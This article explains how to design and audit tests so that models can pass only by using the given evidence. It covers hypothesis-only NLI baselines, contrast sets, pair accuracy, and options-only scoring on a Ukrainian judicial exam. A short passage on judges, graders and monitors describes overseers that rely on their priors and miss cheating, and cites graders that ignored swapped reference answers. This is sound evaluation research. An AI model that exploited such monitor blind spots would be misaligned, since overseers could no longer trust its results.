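# Designing tests a model can pass only by using the evidence it is given

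## What it means for a test to require its evidence

A reading comprehension test gives people a passage and asks questions about it, and the score should measure how well they understood the passage. Researchers test language models in the same way, often replacing the passage with a document, an image, search results or a transcript. A long-standing weakness of this method is that some questions can be answered without the evidence. For example, RACE++, a large set of English exam questions for Chinese high school students, contains the question "What is Google used mainly for?" The options are commanding the gateway, searching for information, storing reference books and providing extra space. Anyone who knows what Google is can pick the right option without reading the passage that came with the question.

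Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, measured how well a model can answer reading comprehension questions without the passages. They trained one model on the full RACE++ questions and another on the same questions with every passage deleted. The model with passages scored 85% and the model without them scored 57%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Three graduate students, also working without passages, averaged 92% on the 100 questions where the passage-free model was most confident and 32% on the 100 where it was least confident.

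Examiners knew about the problem decades earlier. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, found that college students scored well above chance on the SAT reading task without the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked school students how they answered without the passages. They mostly chose answers that fitted the other questions in the set, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and answers.

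### Terms and the basic requirement

The *evidence* in a test item is the part of the input that should determine the answer, such as a passage or an image. A *prior* is anything that lets a model favour an answer before it sees the evidence. Priors include base rates, patterns in the wording of questions, and *parametric knowledge*, meaning facts stored in the model's weights during training. A *shortcut* is a cue that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability the test should measure. Another RACE++ item asks for the name of Mina's sister and includes David as an option, which anyone can rule out without reading the passage.

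A *partial-input baseline* is the score a model gets when testers withhold part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the classic method, in which testers choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from both the training and test examples, train a model from scratch on what remains, and test it. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, kept the passage and removed the question. Their models still got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks in the bAbI dataset.

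With recent models, testers often skip the training and prompt an existing model without the evidence. The test is *closed-book* when the model has no document or search tool and must answer from parametric knowledge alone. A prompted model relies mostly on what it already knew, whereas a model trained on the cut-down examples can learn the quirks of one dataset.

An item consists of a question *q*, evidence *e* and a correct answer *y*, with any answer options counted as part of *q*. The basic requirement is that the best predictor that sees only *q* should do no better than chance. This predictor picks the most likely answer to each question, so its accuracy is the average over questions of the largest value of P(*y* | *q*). With *k* options, this average is at least 1/*k*, and it equals 1/*k* only if, for every question, all *k* answers are equally likely given *q* alone. Liusie and colleagues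 turn the same idea into a score for single questions. They take the entropy *H*, in bits, of the answer probabilities from a model that answers without the passage, and compute 2 to the power *H*, the "effective number of options". A four-option question scores 4 if the model gives every option equal probability and 1 if it gives one option all the probability.

Most tests cannot literally require their evidence. If each question appears once, with one passage, a table listing the answer to every question scores 100% without using the passages. A model that memorised the test during training is close to being such a table. In practice, testers can measure only whether any predictor they tried beats chance from the question alone.

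Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, build this limit into their definition of a benchmark's "exploitability", which is the accuracy of the best attacker in a stated set, minus chance. They audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. On 35 of them, attackers that never saw a frame came within five points of a strong model that had the video, or beat it. The share was 19% among benchmarks released through 2024 and 34% among those from 2025 and 2026. On 17 of the 35, attackers did this with only the answer options or the most frequent answer position. Song and colleagues note that this happened especially where the model with the video was itself near chance, so a benchmark can be among the 35 because its questions are too hard for that model even with the video, as well as because its answers are easy to guess.

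Passing such an audit proves less than failing it, because a shortcut can itself depend on the evidence. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to label how the second sentence relates to the first. They planted a code word in each sentence so that the two code words together determined the label. For example, A with B meant one label, A with F another, and A with D the third. A model given only one sentence does no better than chance, but a model given both can score 100% by reading the code words, without understanding either sentence. The test is therefore worthless even though it requires the evidence.

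### Three claims that a single score runs together

People easily confuse three claims: that an item requires its evidence, that a model used the evidence on that item, and that the model drew the right conclusion from it. The first is about the test, and the other two are about the model. In the item about Mina's sister, the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David, and the passage gives the sister's name as Emma but also mentions a Sue. A model that answers Jenny without the passage and Sue with it has used the passage but misread it. A model that answers Emma both times is right, but its answers don't show whether it used the passage.

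Partial-input baselines can show that a test doesn't require its evidence, but they don't show whether a model given the full input uses that evidence. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took sentence pairs that simple models could already label, in many cases from the second sentence alone, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the flawed data, but with the full input, mostly gave the new correct label. It got between 76% and 90% right in five of the six kinds of label change on their main dataset. In the sixth, where a neutral pair became one in which the second sentence follows from the first, it got 42%. The title is therefore a little too strong, but it is right to distinguish between whether a model could ignore the evidence, which a good score without the evidence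 shows, and whether it does.

Researchers had this argument earlier about students taking the SAT. Katz and colleagues found that students' scores without passages correlated with their verbal SAT scores, and concluded that the reading task substantially measures things other than comprehension. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, their later reply to critics, reports a 1994 objection by Freedle and Kostin that features of the passages explained much of the variation in how hard the items were, sometimes more than half, while features of the questions explained little. The objection has some force, because students' scores without a passage don't establish how they answer when they have one.

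To test whether a model used its evidence, then, someone has to change the evidence, hold the rest fixed and see whether the answer moves. To test whether it drew the right conclusion, the answer must also move to the right place. It helps to add a condition in which the model gets only the relevant passages, since a model may fail on a long document because it never found them. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares scores with no evidence, with the full document, with passages that a search step retrieved, and with the relevant passages isolated. The measure is the share of the possible gain that a model recovers:

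(score in the condition − score with no evidence) / (score with isolated evidence − score with no evidence)

Suppose two models both score 0.60 on the full document and 0.90 when given only the relevant passages. Without evidence, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.50. With the full document, the first gains 0.50 of a possible 0.80, or about 63%, and the second gains 0.10 of a possible 0.40, or 25%. Their ordinary accuracy is the same. As Xia says, this percentage describes behaviour across a set of items and does not identify the computation behind any one answer.

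### Three families of design

The simplest design tests a model with and without the evidence and compares the scores. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) does this for questions about Mexican regulations, which are public documents that models may have seen in training. The models answered 16% to 36% of the questions correctly without the evidence and 97% to 100% with it, and no model got a question wrong with the evidence after getting it right without. Memory does not explain the high scores. But when a model got a question right both times, the comparison can't show whether it used the evidence or its memory the second time.

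Testers also withhold evidence before using a test, to find and remove questions that models can answer without it. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory over long contexts, tested three models closed-book on all 1,604 questions and removed 190 that several models could answer. The filtering makes those three models score lower closed-book than they would on fresh questions, because the remaining questions are mostly ones they had failed.

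Another family of designs changes the evidence so that the correct answer changes. Two items form a *minimal pair* if they differ in one small respect that flips the answer. A *contrast set* extends the idea to several small edits of one item. A model that uses only the question, such as a table of memorised answers, cannot get both items in a pair right, because the question is the same and the correct answers differ. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that such tests have only negative predictive power, because a failure reveals a fault but a pass covers only the edits that somebody thought to make.

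The remaining kind of test uses facts that cannot have been in the model's training data, such as invented people, private records or events after its training ended. The model can't answer from memory, though base rates and badly chosen answer options can still help it guess. A variant uses facts that have changed, so what the model learned in training may be outdated. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests search-equipped models on such facts, including facts about people who have died, and counts outdated answers separately from other errors. The separate count is useful because an outdated answer probably came from the model's memory or an old page.

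### The arithmetic of pairs

Suppose a test is made of pairs of items that ask the same yes/no question but give different evidence, so that the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model that ignores the evidence and follows a fixed rule must give both items the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on individual items but 0% on *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs with both answers right. A model that guesses independently on each item, saying yes with probability *p*, gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%.

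Now let a model use the evidence correctly on a share *u* of the pairs and fall back on its prior for the rest.

- Item accuracy = *u* + (1 − *u*)/2
- Pair accuracy = *u*

If item accuracy is 80%, then *u* is 60%, which means the model uses its evidence on 60% of pairs.

This depends on the fallback being a fixed answer. If the model flips a coin instead, item accuracy is still 80%, but lucky guesses raise pair accuracy to 70%. Real scores can show which kind of fallback is at work, because pair accuracy always equals twice the item accuracy, minus 100%, plus the share of pairs with both answers wrong. *NaturalBench* (2024), which asks each question about two images with different answers, reports both scores for dozens of models. These four give an idea of the range:

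| Model | Items right | Pairs predicted by the fixed-answer formula | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2% | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (larger version) | 68.9% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 72.2% | 73.4% |

The formula is off by less than two points in each case. For o3, the figures imply exactly one right answer in 25.4% of pairs and none in 1.2%. Random guessing would have produced about half as many pairs with no right answers as pairs with one, so when o3 failed a pair, it was mostly repeating an answer across the two images. BLIP-2 scores above chance on individual items but well below the 25% expected from guessing on pairs. In *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) also expect this pattern from models that rely only on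 visual or textual biases.

Strictly, *u* is the share of pairs on which the evidence overturns the model's preferred answer, so it can miss pairs on which the evidence had a weaker effect. GPT-4o's pair accuracy rose from 65% to 94% when *NaturalBench* adjusted the cut-off between the two candidate answers so that the model had to answer differently for the two images. On the additional pairs, the images had already been affecting the model's probabilities, but not by enough to change its answer.

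### Judges, graders and monitors

This matters more when one system oversees another. A *judge* is a person or model that decides which answer is right, for instance after reading a debate. An automated *grader* is a model that decides whether a candidate answer to a question matches a reference answer. A *monitor* is a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags a property of interest, such as cheating. The debate, the reference answer and the reasoning or actions are their evidence, but each overseer also has a prior. If one transcript in a hundred contains cheating, a monitor that reads nothing and flags nothing is right 99% of the time. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that graders can also rely on their priors, by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and telling the grader to mark by the reference regardless.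 On science questions with the original references, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than GPT-5, at 98.5% against 97.6%. With randomly swapped references, GPT-5 fell only to 95.3%, while GPT-4o fell to 49.8%, about chance. GPT-4o had been right for reasons that had little to do with the reference answer, and the ordinary test could not detect this because the model's prior and the reference nearly always agreed. An overseer that relies on its prior will fail when the obvious expectation is wrong, which is when oversight is most needed.

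## Natural language inference: predicting the answer without the premise

In natural language inference, a model gets two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The premise is the evidence, and the model should take it as true. The answer is *entailment* if the hypothesis must then be true, *contradiction* if it can't be true, and *neutral* if the premise leaves the matter open. Many researchers in the 2010s treated the task as a general test of language understanding, because doing it well requires handling most of what sentences can mean.

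The dataset that made the task popular is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and the premises are captions of photos from Flickr. To get hypotheses, Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a caption without the photo and wrote three more captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and a model that always gives the most common one gets 34.3% of the test set right.

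The labels are mostly sound. When four other workers labelled a tenth of the pairs, the majority label matched the writer's intended label 91% of the time. The problem is that every writer knew the label before writing the sentence.

### How the writers gave the labels away

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows what happened with a set of captions from SNLI. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the true caption, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which replaces the woman and two men with a less specific number of people. The caption that might be true, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a purpose that the premise neither states nor rules out. The false caption, "A woman is not taking money for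 any of her sticks", uses a negation.

All three are reasonable responses to the instructions, but thousands of workers used the same easy methods, so a reader who never sees the premise can often guess which kind of caption a sentence is. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts*. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to contain general words, since a worker can safely replace "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". Neutral ones contain additions like "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Contradictions contain "nobody" and "no". They also contain "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a cue, as about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

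Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the suggested true caption was "There are animals outdoors", which drops the number and uses two of the words that later predicted entailment. The suggested neutral caption used a purpose clause, with puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the sample primed the workers, though they didn't compare them with workers who saw a different sample.

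Researchers are still rediscovering these cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists the same three habits and reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

### Scores without the premise

In 2018, two groups measured how well a classifier could predict the label without the premise. Their classifiers are obsolete, but the method is still in use. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, about twice the score for always giving the most common label. They repeated this on MultiNLI, the dataset introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its hypotheses were collected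 in largely the same way as SNLI's, but its premises came from more varied sources, such as fiction and telephone speech. FastText scored 53.9% on one MultiNLI test set and 52.3% on the other, against about 35% for the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) covered a wider range of data, ten datasets in all, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They took InferSent, a neural network that was then close to the best on SNLI, removed the part that reads the premise, and trained the rest on these datasets.

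| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Templates about who or what took part in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | School science questions and answers turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
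| JOCI | Programs that generate likely consequences | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | The premise with one word automatically replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | The premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADD-1 | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Existing sentences altered by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

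The gains are largest, as expected, in datasets where people wrote the hypotheses for the task. But SPR has no human-written hypotheses, and the hypothesis-only model still beat 80.6%, the best published result for models given the premise. SPR's hypotheses are statements like "Experts were sentient" (true) and "The campaign was sentient" (false), which a model can label correctly from general facts about experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of flaw from a give-away word, since the model is using something true about the world. The items still fail as tests of inference, because they can be answered without the premise.

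On FN+, the cue was bad grammar. The automatic replacements sometimes produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations", and these sentences were usually labeled not entailed. When Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand, 88% of the hypotheses the model had correctly labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labeled not entailed. Someone designing a paraphrase test would be unlikely to look for this cue, which is a good reason to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Researchers now run the same check on other tasks, using baselines such as options-only for multiple-choice exams and claim-only for fact-checking.

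### Easy and hard items

Without the premise, fastText got two thirds of the SNLI test items right. To see how much of a good model's score comes from cues in the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues called those items "easy" and the rest "hard", then scored three of the best models of the time on both sets, with the premise included. The strongest, DIIN, got 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The other two had similar gaps. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on cues in the hypothesis.

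The results don't fully support that claim. The hard items are by definition those on which the cues led fastText to the wrong answer, so a model that used only those cues would score about zero on them. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it was using something else, most likely the premise. The gap is still evidence that cues matter, but part of it may be because the hard items contain unusual sentences that would be difficult anyway.

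Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, defined hard items more strictly. They searched the training hypotheses for short word patterns that strongly predict a label, and counted a test item as hard only if all such patterns in it pointed to a wrong answer. In one hard item, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The correct label is entailment, but 83% of hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions, and 82% of those containing "his way" are neutral. InferSent, this time with the premise, scored 97.2% on the easy items and 58.9% on the hard ones. RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text before its training on SNLI, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. Better pretraining narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23.

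One remedy is to delete training examples whose answers can be predicted without the premise. Liu and colleagues tried this at several levels of strictness. In one run they kept 44% of the SNLI training set and retrained InferSent. It scored 61.5% on hard items, compared with 56.0% for a version trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, but its score on easy items fell from 96.9% to 86.4%.

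Deleting examples can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word predict that a hypothesis is *not* a contradiction. Some easy examples also teach a model things it should know, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues see the fault in the proportions of the examples rather than in any single one, so they suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead of removing them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) takes a milder approach. It keeps all the examples but gives less weight in training to those with strong artifacts, which a hypothesis-only model helps to identify.

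### When language models write the hypotheses

Most people would now use a language model to write sentences in an afternoon rather than pay 2,500 people to do it. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this also removes the shortcuts that bored workers take. They gave the original SNLI instructions, almost word for word, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of the SNLI training premises. They then used BERT, a small pretrained language model, to train classifiers on the hypotheses alone.

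The classifier scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, so the problem was worse in the model-written hypotheses. At least some of the cues were the same, because a classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human-written ones (72%). GPT-4 apparently used these cues more consistently than people did. It also introduced cues of its own, such as the phrase "swimming in a pool", which appears in more than 10,000 of the roughly 44,500 contradictions it wrote for training.

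Checking the labels would not have revealed any of this. Proebsting and Poliak looked at 300 pairs from each source and agreed with GPT-4's labels 94% of the time, slightly more often than with SNLI's.

The longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), adds that ten words can correctly classify more than 60% of the hypotheses from each of the three models, while the best ten words for the human-written hypotheses do barely better than always guessing the most common label. It also lends some support to the idea that the sample caption primed the workers. The words "someone" and "catch" identify Llama's neutral sentences, and both appear in the sample neutral sentence in its prompt.

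The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. Human workers had a page of advice that told them not to reuse one sentence for many captions, while the models generated each set of three without access to the others. Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt and deliberately left the output unfiltered, and all three models are several generations old. The finding is best read as a warning about what models produce by default. A more recent dataset, discussed below, shows how much careful prompting and filtering can help.

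### Does a model that has the premise ignore it?

Hypothesis-only scores come from models that cannot see the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger tested a model that could see it, using edited pairs in which a rewritten premise changes the correct label. The model was a RoBERTa trained on SNLI, which scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise.

In one item, the premise describes a little girl in a pink hat walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the new premise, the girl sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara. This premise entails the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis and all its cues are unchanged.

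RoBERTa's answers mostly followed such changes, and it did best on edits like this one, which changed the answer from contradiction to entailment. A crude word-counting classifier, given both sentences, got only 16% of the edited SNLI items right, so no obvious word in the new premises gave away the answer. Srikanth and Rudinger got similar results on a second set of 300 items, in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. After they edited the hypothesis to reverse the answer, RoBERTa got about three-quarters of the items right.

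RoBERTa mostly missed only one kind of change, from neutral to entailment, where it often kept predicting neutral. Its success on items like the one with the ox shows that it had no general difficulty recognising entailment. Perhaps the cues for neutral are harder to override, since a hypothesis with an added purpose or detail looks like something the premise could not fully support. Srikanth and Rudinger do not test this explanation.

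Their result is about RoBERTa. It doesn't show that the models of 2018 used the premise, since none of these studies tested those models on edited premises. It also doesn't show that RoBERTa is unaffected by cues in the hypothesis. A model can use the premise and still be influenced by such cues, and Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa still does much worse when they are misleading.

Some models also neglect the premise because they rely on what they learned in training. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B with four worked examples in the prompt and no special training on the dataset. To measure whether a model remembered a hypothesis from its training text, they asked it separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They also replaced the relation in the premise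 with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which no longer entails that he is a politician from Texas. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly say that a premise entailed a hypothesis when they had labeled the hypothesis true when asked about it separately. Removing every give-away word that crowd workers left in the dataset would not remove this bias, because it comes from the models' own training.

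These models are also old, and current ones may do better. But nobody could have inferred either their failure or RoBERTa's success from a hypothesis-only score. A high hypothesis-only score discredits the test and any claim about understanding based on an ordinary score on that test, but it does not discredit the model.

### Datasets that pass the check and still leak

A low hypothesis-only score does not guarantee that the test is sound either, as the code-word dataset of Feng and colleagues showed. They also built an even simpler counterexample. They made three copies of each SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. So "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". No model can get more than a third of the items right from the hypothesis alone, but a model that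 sees the premise can read the answer there.

Nobody would publish that dataset, so Feng and colleagues also looked for the same weakness in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, which means that one word was enough to solve 15% of the items the classifier had been getting wrong.

One of these items has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." The answer is contradiction, because the boy is smiling. The hypothesis-only classifier answered entailment, and the training examples most similar to the item in its internal representation were entailed sentences about crying boys. When it was also given the word "camera", it switched to contradiction, and the most similar training examples became ones in which a child smiles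 at a camera and the hypothesis has a child crying. A camera doesn't contradict crying, but the classifier had learned that the two words tend to occur together in SNLI contradictions, so it got the right answer without being given the word "smiling". A hypothesis-only baseline can't find this kind of shortcut, because the shortcut depends on a word in the premise.

The same blind spot affects datasets whose makers filter out whatever a partial-input model can solve. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, which tests whether a model can choose how a described situation continues. Its makers selected wrong answers that a group of partial-input models could not tell from the right ones, but BERT, given the full input, then solved it easily.

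Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to make *SEA-NLI*, a dataset about Southeast Asian culture. In one of their examples, Dan buys a Golden Pillow at a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that Dan bought a bedding item. The hypothesis contradicts the premise because a Golden Pillow is a kind of durian. To avoid the flaws of earlier datasets, their prompt prohibited contradictions by simple negation, hedging words in neutral sentences and large differences in length. They then ran two classifiers over the results, had GPT-5.2 rewrite the items that were too easy, and asked native speakers to check what remained.

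As a final check, Chomphooyod and colleagues asked two versions of Google's Gemma 3 to label the hypotheses without the premises. The models scored between 21% and 29%, compared with 77% to 88% with the premises. Since random guessing would give 33%, the researchers conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

The appendix by Chomphooyod and colleagues gives reason for doubt. They tried a rule based only on how many words the two sentences share, which labels high overlap entailment, middling overlap contradiction and low overlap neutral. It scored 54% on the larger part of the dataset, only slightly below the 57% it scored before filtering. No hypothesis-only model could have found this cue, because measuring overlap requires both sentences. On the smaller "hard" part, a rule that labels the longest hypotheses entailment and the shortest neutral also scored 54%. Chomphooyod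 and colleagues attribute this to the large share of entailments in that part. But this rule doesn't use the premise, and it scored about twice as high as the models meant to detect such cues.

The models probably missed it for two reasons. First, unlike the classifiers of 2018 and 2024, they were not trained on the dataset, so they could not learn that longer hypotheses tend to be entailed. Second, a model that has no premise may sensibly answer "neutral" most of the time, which lowers its F1 score because F1 is averaged over the labels. On a balanced set, a model that always answers "neutral" is right 33% of the time but has an average F1 of only 17%. The models' scores of 21% to 24% on the larger part may therefore mean little more than that they rarely gave another answer. Finding out whether the hypotheses leak the answer would require training a classifier on them, and even if that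 classifier failed, the result would not rule out the overlap cue.

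## Professional exams: answering from the options alone

Professional exams often use multiple-choice questions with no passage attached. The question is then the evidence, since it determines which option is right. Testers find out whether a model needs the question by showing it only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four language models on three general benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct.

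*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) applied the method to the written test for Ukraine's appellate court candidates. The commission that runs the test published all its questions and official answers in July 2024, and Ovcharov extracted 11,990 four-option questions. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently. In translation, the options are to exercise property rights in protected intellectual property, to dispose of a bank deposit made in the child's own name, to perform minor everyday transactions, and to perform various everyday transactions. The third is right. The fourth differs from it by one word, and "various everyday transactions" is not legal language. Someone who knows the civil code could probably pick the right option without seeing the question.

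### How the filter worked

Ovcharov first tried to remove the questions that a model could answer this way. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, saw the options of each question eight times in random orders and chose the likeliest answer each time. If it chose correctly five or more times, Ovcharov dropped the question. A model guessing at random has a 25% chance of being right each time, so the probability of five or more correct guesses is

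P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(8, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(8−k), for k from 5 to 8, which is about 0.027.

At that rate, random guessing would remove about 330 of the 11,990 questions. The filter removed 3,862, including nine because Haiku gave too few readable answers. Haiku was right in 38.3% of all trials. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with the 0.2 expected from random guessing.

The last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it assumes that a model with no useful information guesses afresh each time the order changes. If a model always picks the longest option, and length is unrelated to correctness, it will pick the same option in all eight orders. It will then be right every time on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest. Haiku's 1,419 perfect results could therefore partly reflect stable preferences. The average of 38.3% is better evidence that the options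 give away answers, because preferences unrelated to the right answer would average 25%.

### A stronger model still finds the answers

On the 8,128 questions that remained after filtering, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question. Its score fell below 25% because the filter had kept the questions on which its preferred option was usually wrong. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions.

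The filter did lower scores somewhat. Ovcharov also tested the models on a sample of the removed questions, so weighting the results for kept and removed questions by the size of each group gives an estimate of each model's score on the whole exam. The estimate for GPT-5.6 is about 60%, so the filter lowered its score by only nine points. The estimate for Amazon's weaker Nova Pro is about 36.5%, and the filter lowered its score to 23.2%.

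Nova Pro's score probably fell more because it chose the same option as Haiku about half the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5.6. When the filter keeps questions that Haiku gets wrong, it also keeps many that similar models get wrong. Those models' low scores therefore make the remaining questions seem harder to answer from the options alone than they are.

Filtering a benchmark's questions can still leave cues in the options. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, selected to reduce flaws such as these cues. Models prompted with only the options scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the options alone, it got 93% right on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*).

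Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test. *MIRAGE* (2026) goes further for image benchmarks. Its B-Clean filter removes every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. Using more models should help, but it doesn't guarantee a clean test. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues removed reading questions that at least two of three models could answer without the passage. Without the passage, eight other models still kept an average of 44% of their accuracy on the remaining questions.

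A filter can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 in September, according to *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026). Ovcharov conjectures that each new generation will find more answers in the options, but the correlation between ability and blind scores comes mostly from two strong models.

### Recognition or a favourite letter

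A blind score above 25% doesn't always mean that a model recognised anything. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of them. Ovcharov calculated what each model would score from such a habit alone:

Expected score = Σ (share of answers the model gives to a letter) × (share of questions for which that letter is right)

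For Llama this comes to 28.7%, almost exactly what it scored. Ovcharov tested 18 models besides Haiku, and only four scored more than about three points above what their letter habits alone would give. The table shows those four and some of the others.

| Model | Score without the question | Expected from letter habit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
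| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | 24.6% | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (did the filtering) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

A more direct method is to move the right answer. The tester measures the model's accuracy with the right answer first in every question, then second, third and fourth. If the model ignores the content of the options, it will be right exactly as often as it picks the letter of the right answer. At its usual rates of picking each letter, Llama would score about 92% when the answer is A, 0% when it is B, 7% when it is C and 1% when it is D. These scores add up to 100% because the model always picks one of the four letters, so their average is 25% however strongly it favors one of them. Any average above 25% must come from the content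 of the options.

Ovcharov ran this version on three other models, using 400 of the filtered questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly tended to pick the last option. It scored 12.2% when the right answer was A and 65.0% when it was D, but its average was 35.7%, so it was also recognising right answers. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% wherever the right answer was placed. Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which was indistinguishable from guessing on this test.

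### What the stronger models might be recognising

Perhaps the right options quote the law and the wrong ones don't. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of every option. In 19.6% of the questions, exactly one option turned up, and it was the right one 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov counts every other question as wrong, which gives an accuracy of 12.8%, and concludes that the models weren't relying on quotation. But someone who guessed on the other questions would get about 33% overall, not far below Haiku's 38.3%, so quotation could be a useful cue. A sample of about 200 questions gives better evidence that the models weren't relying on it. Haiku did somewhat better when the right option quoted a statute and Sonnet did somewhat worse, but neither difference was larger than chance could explain.

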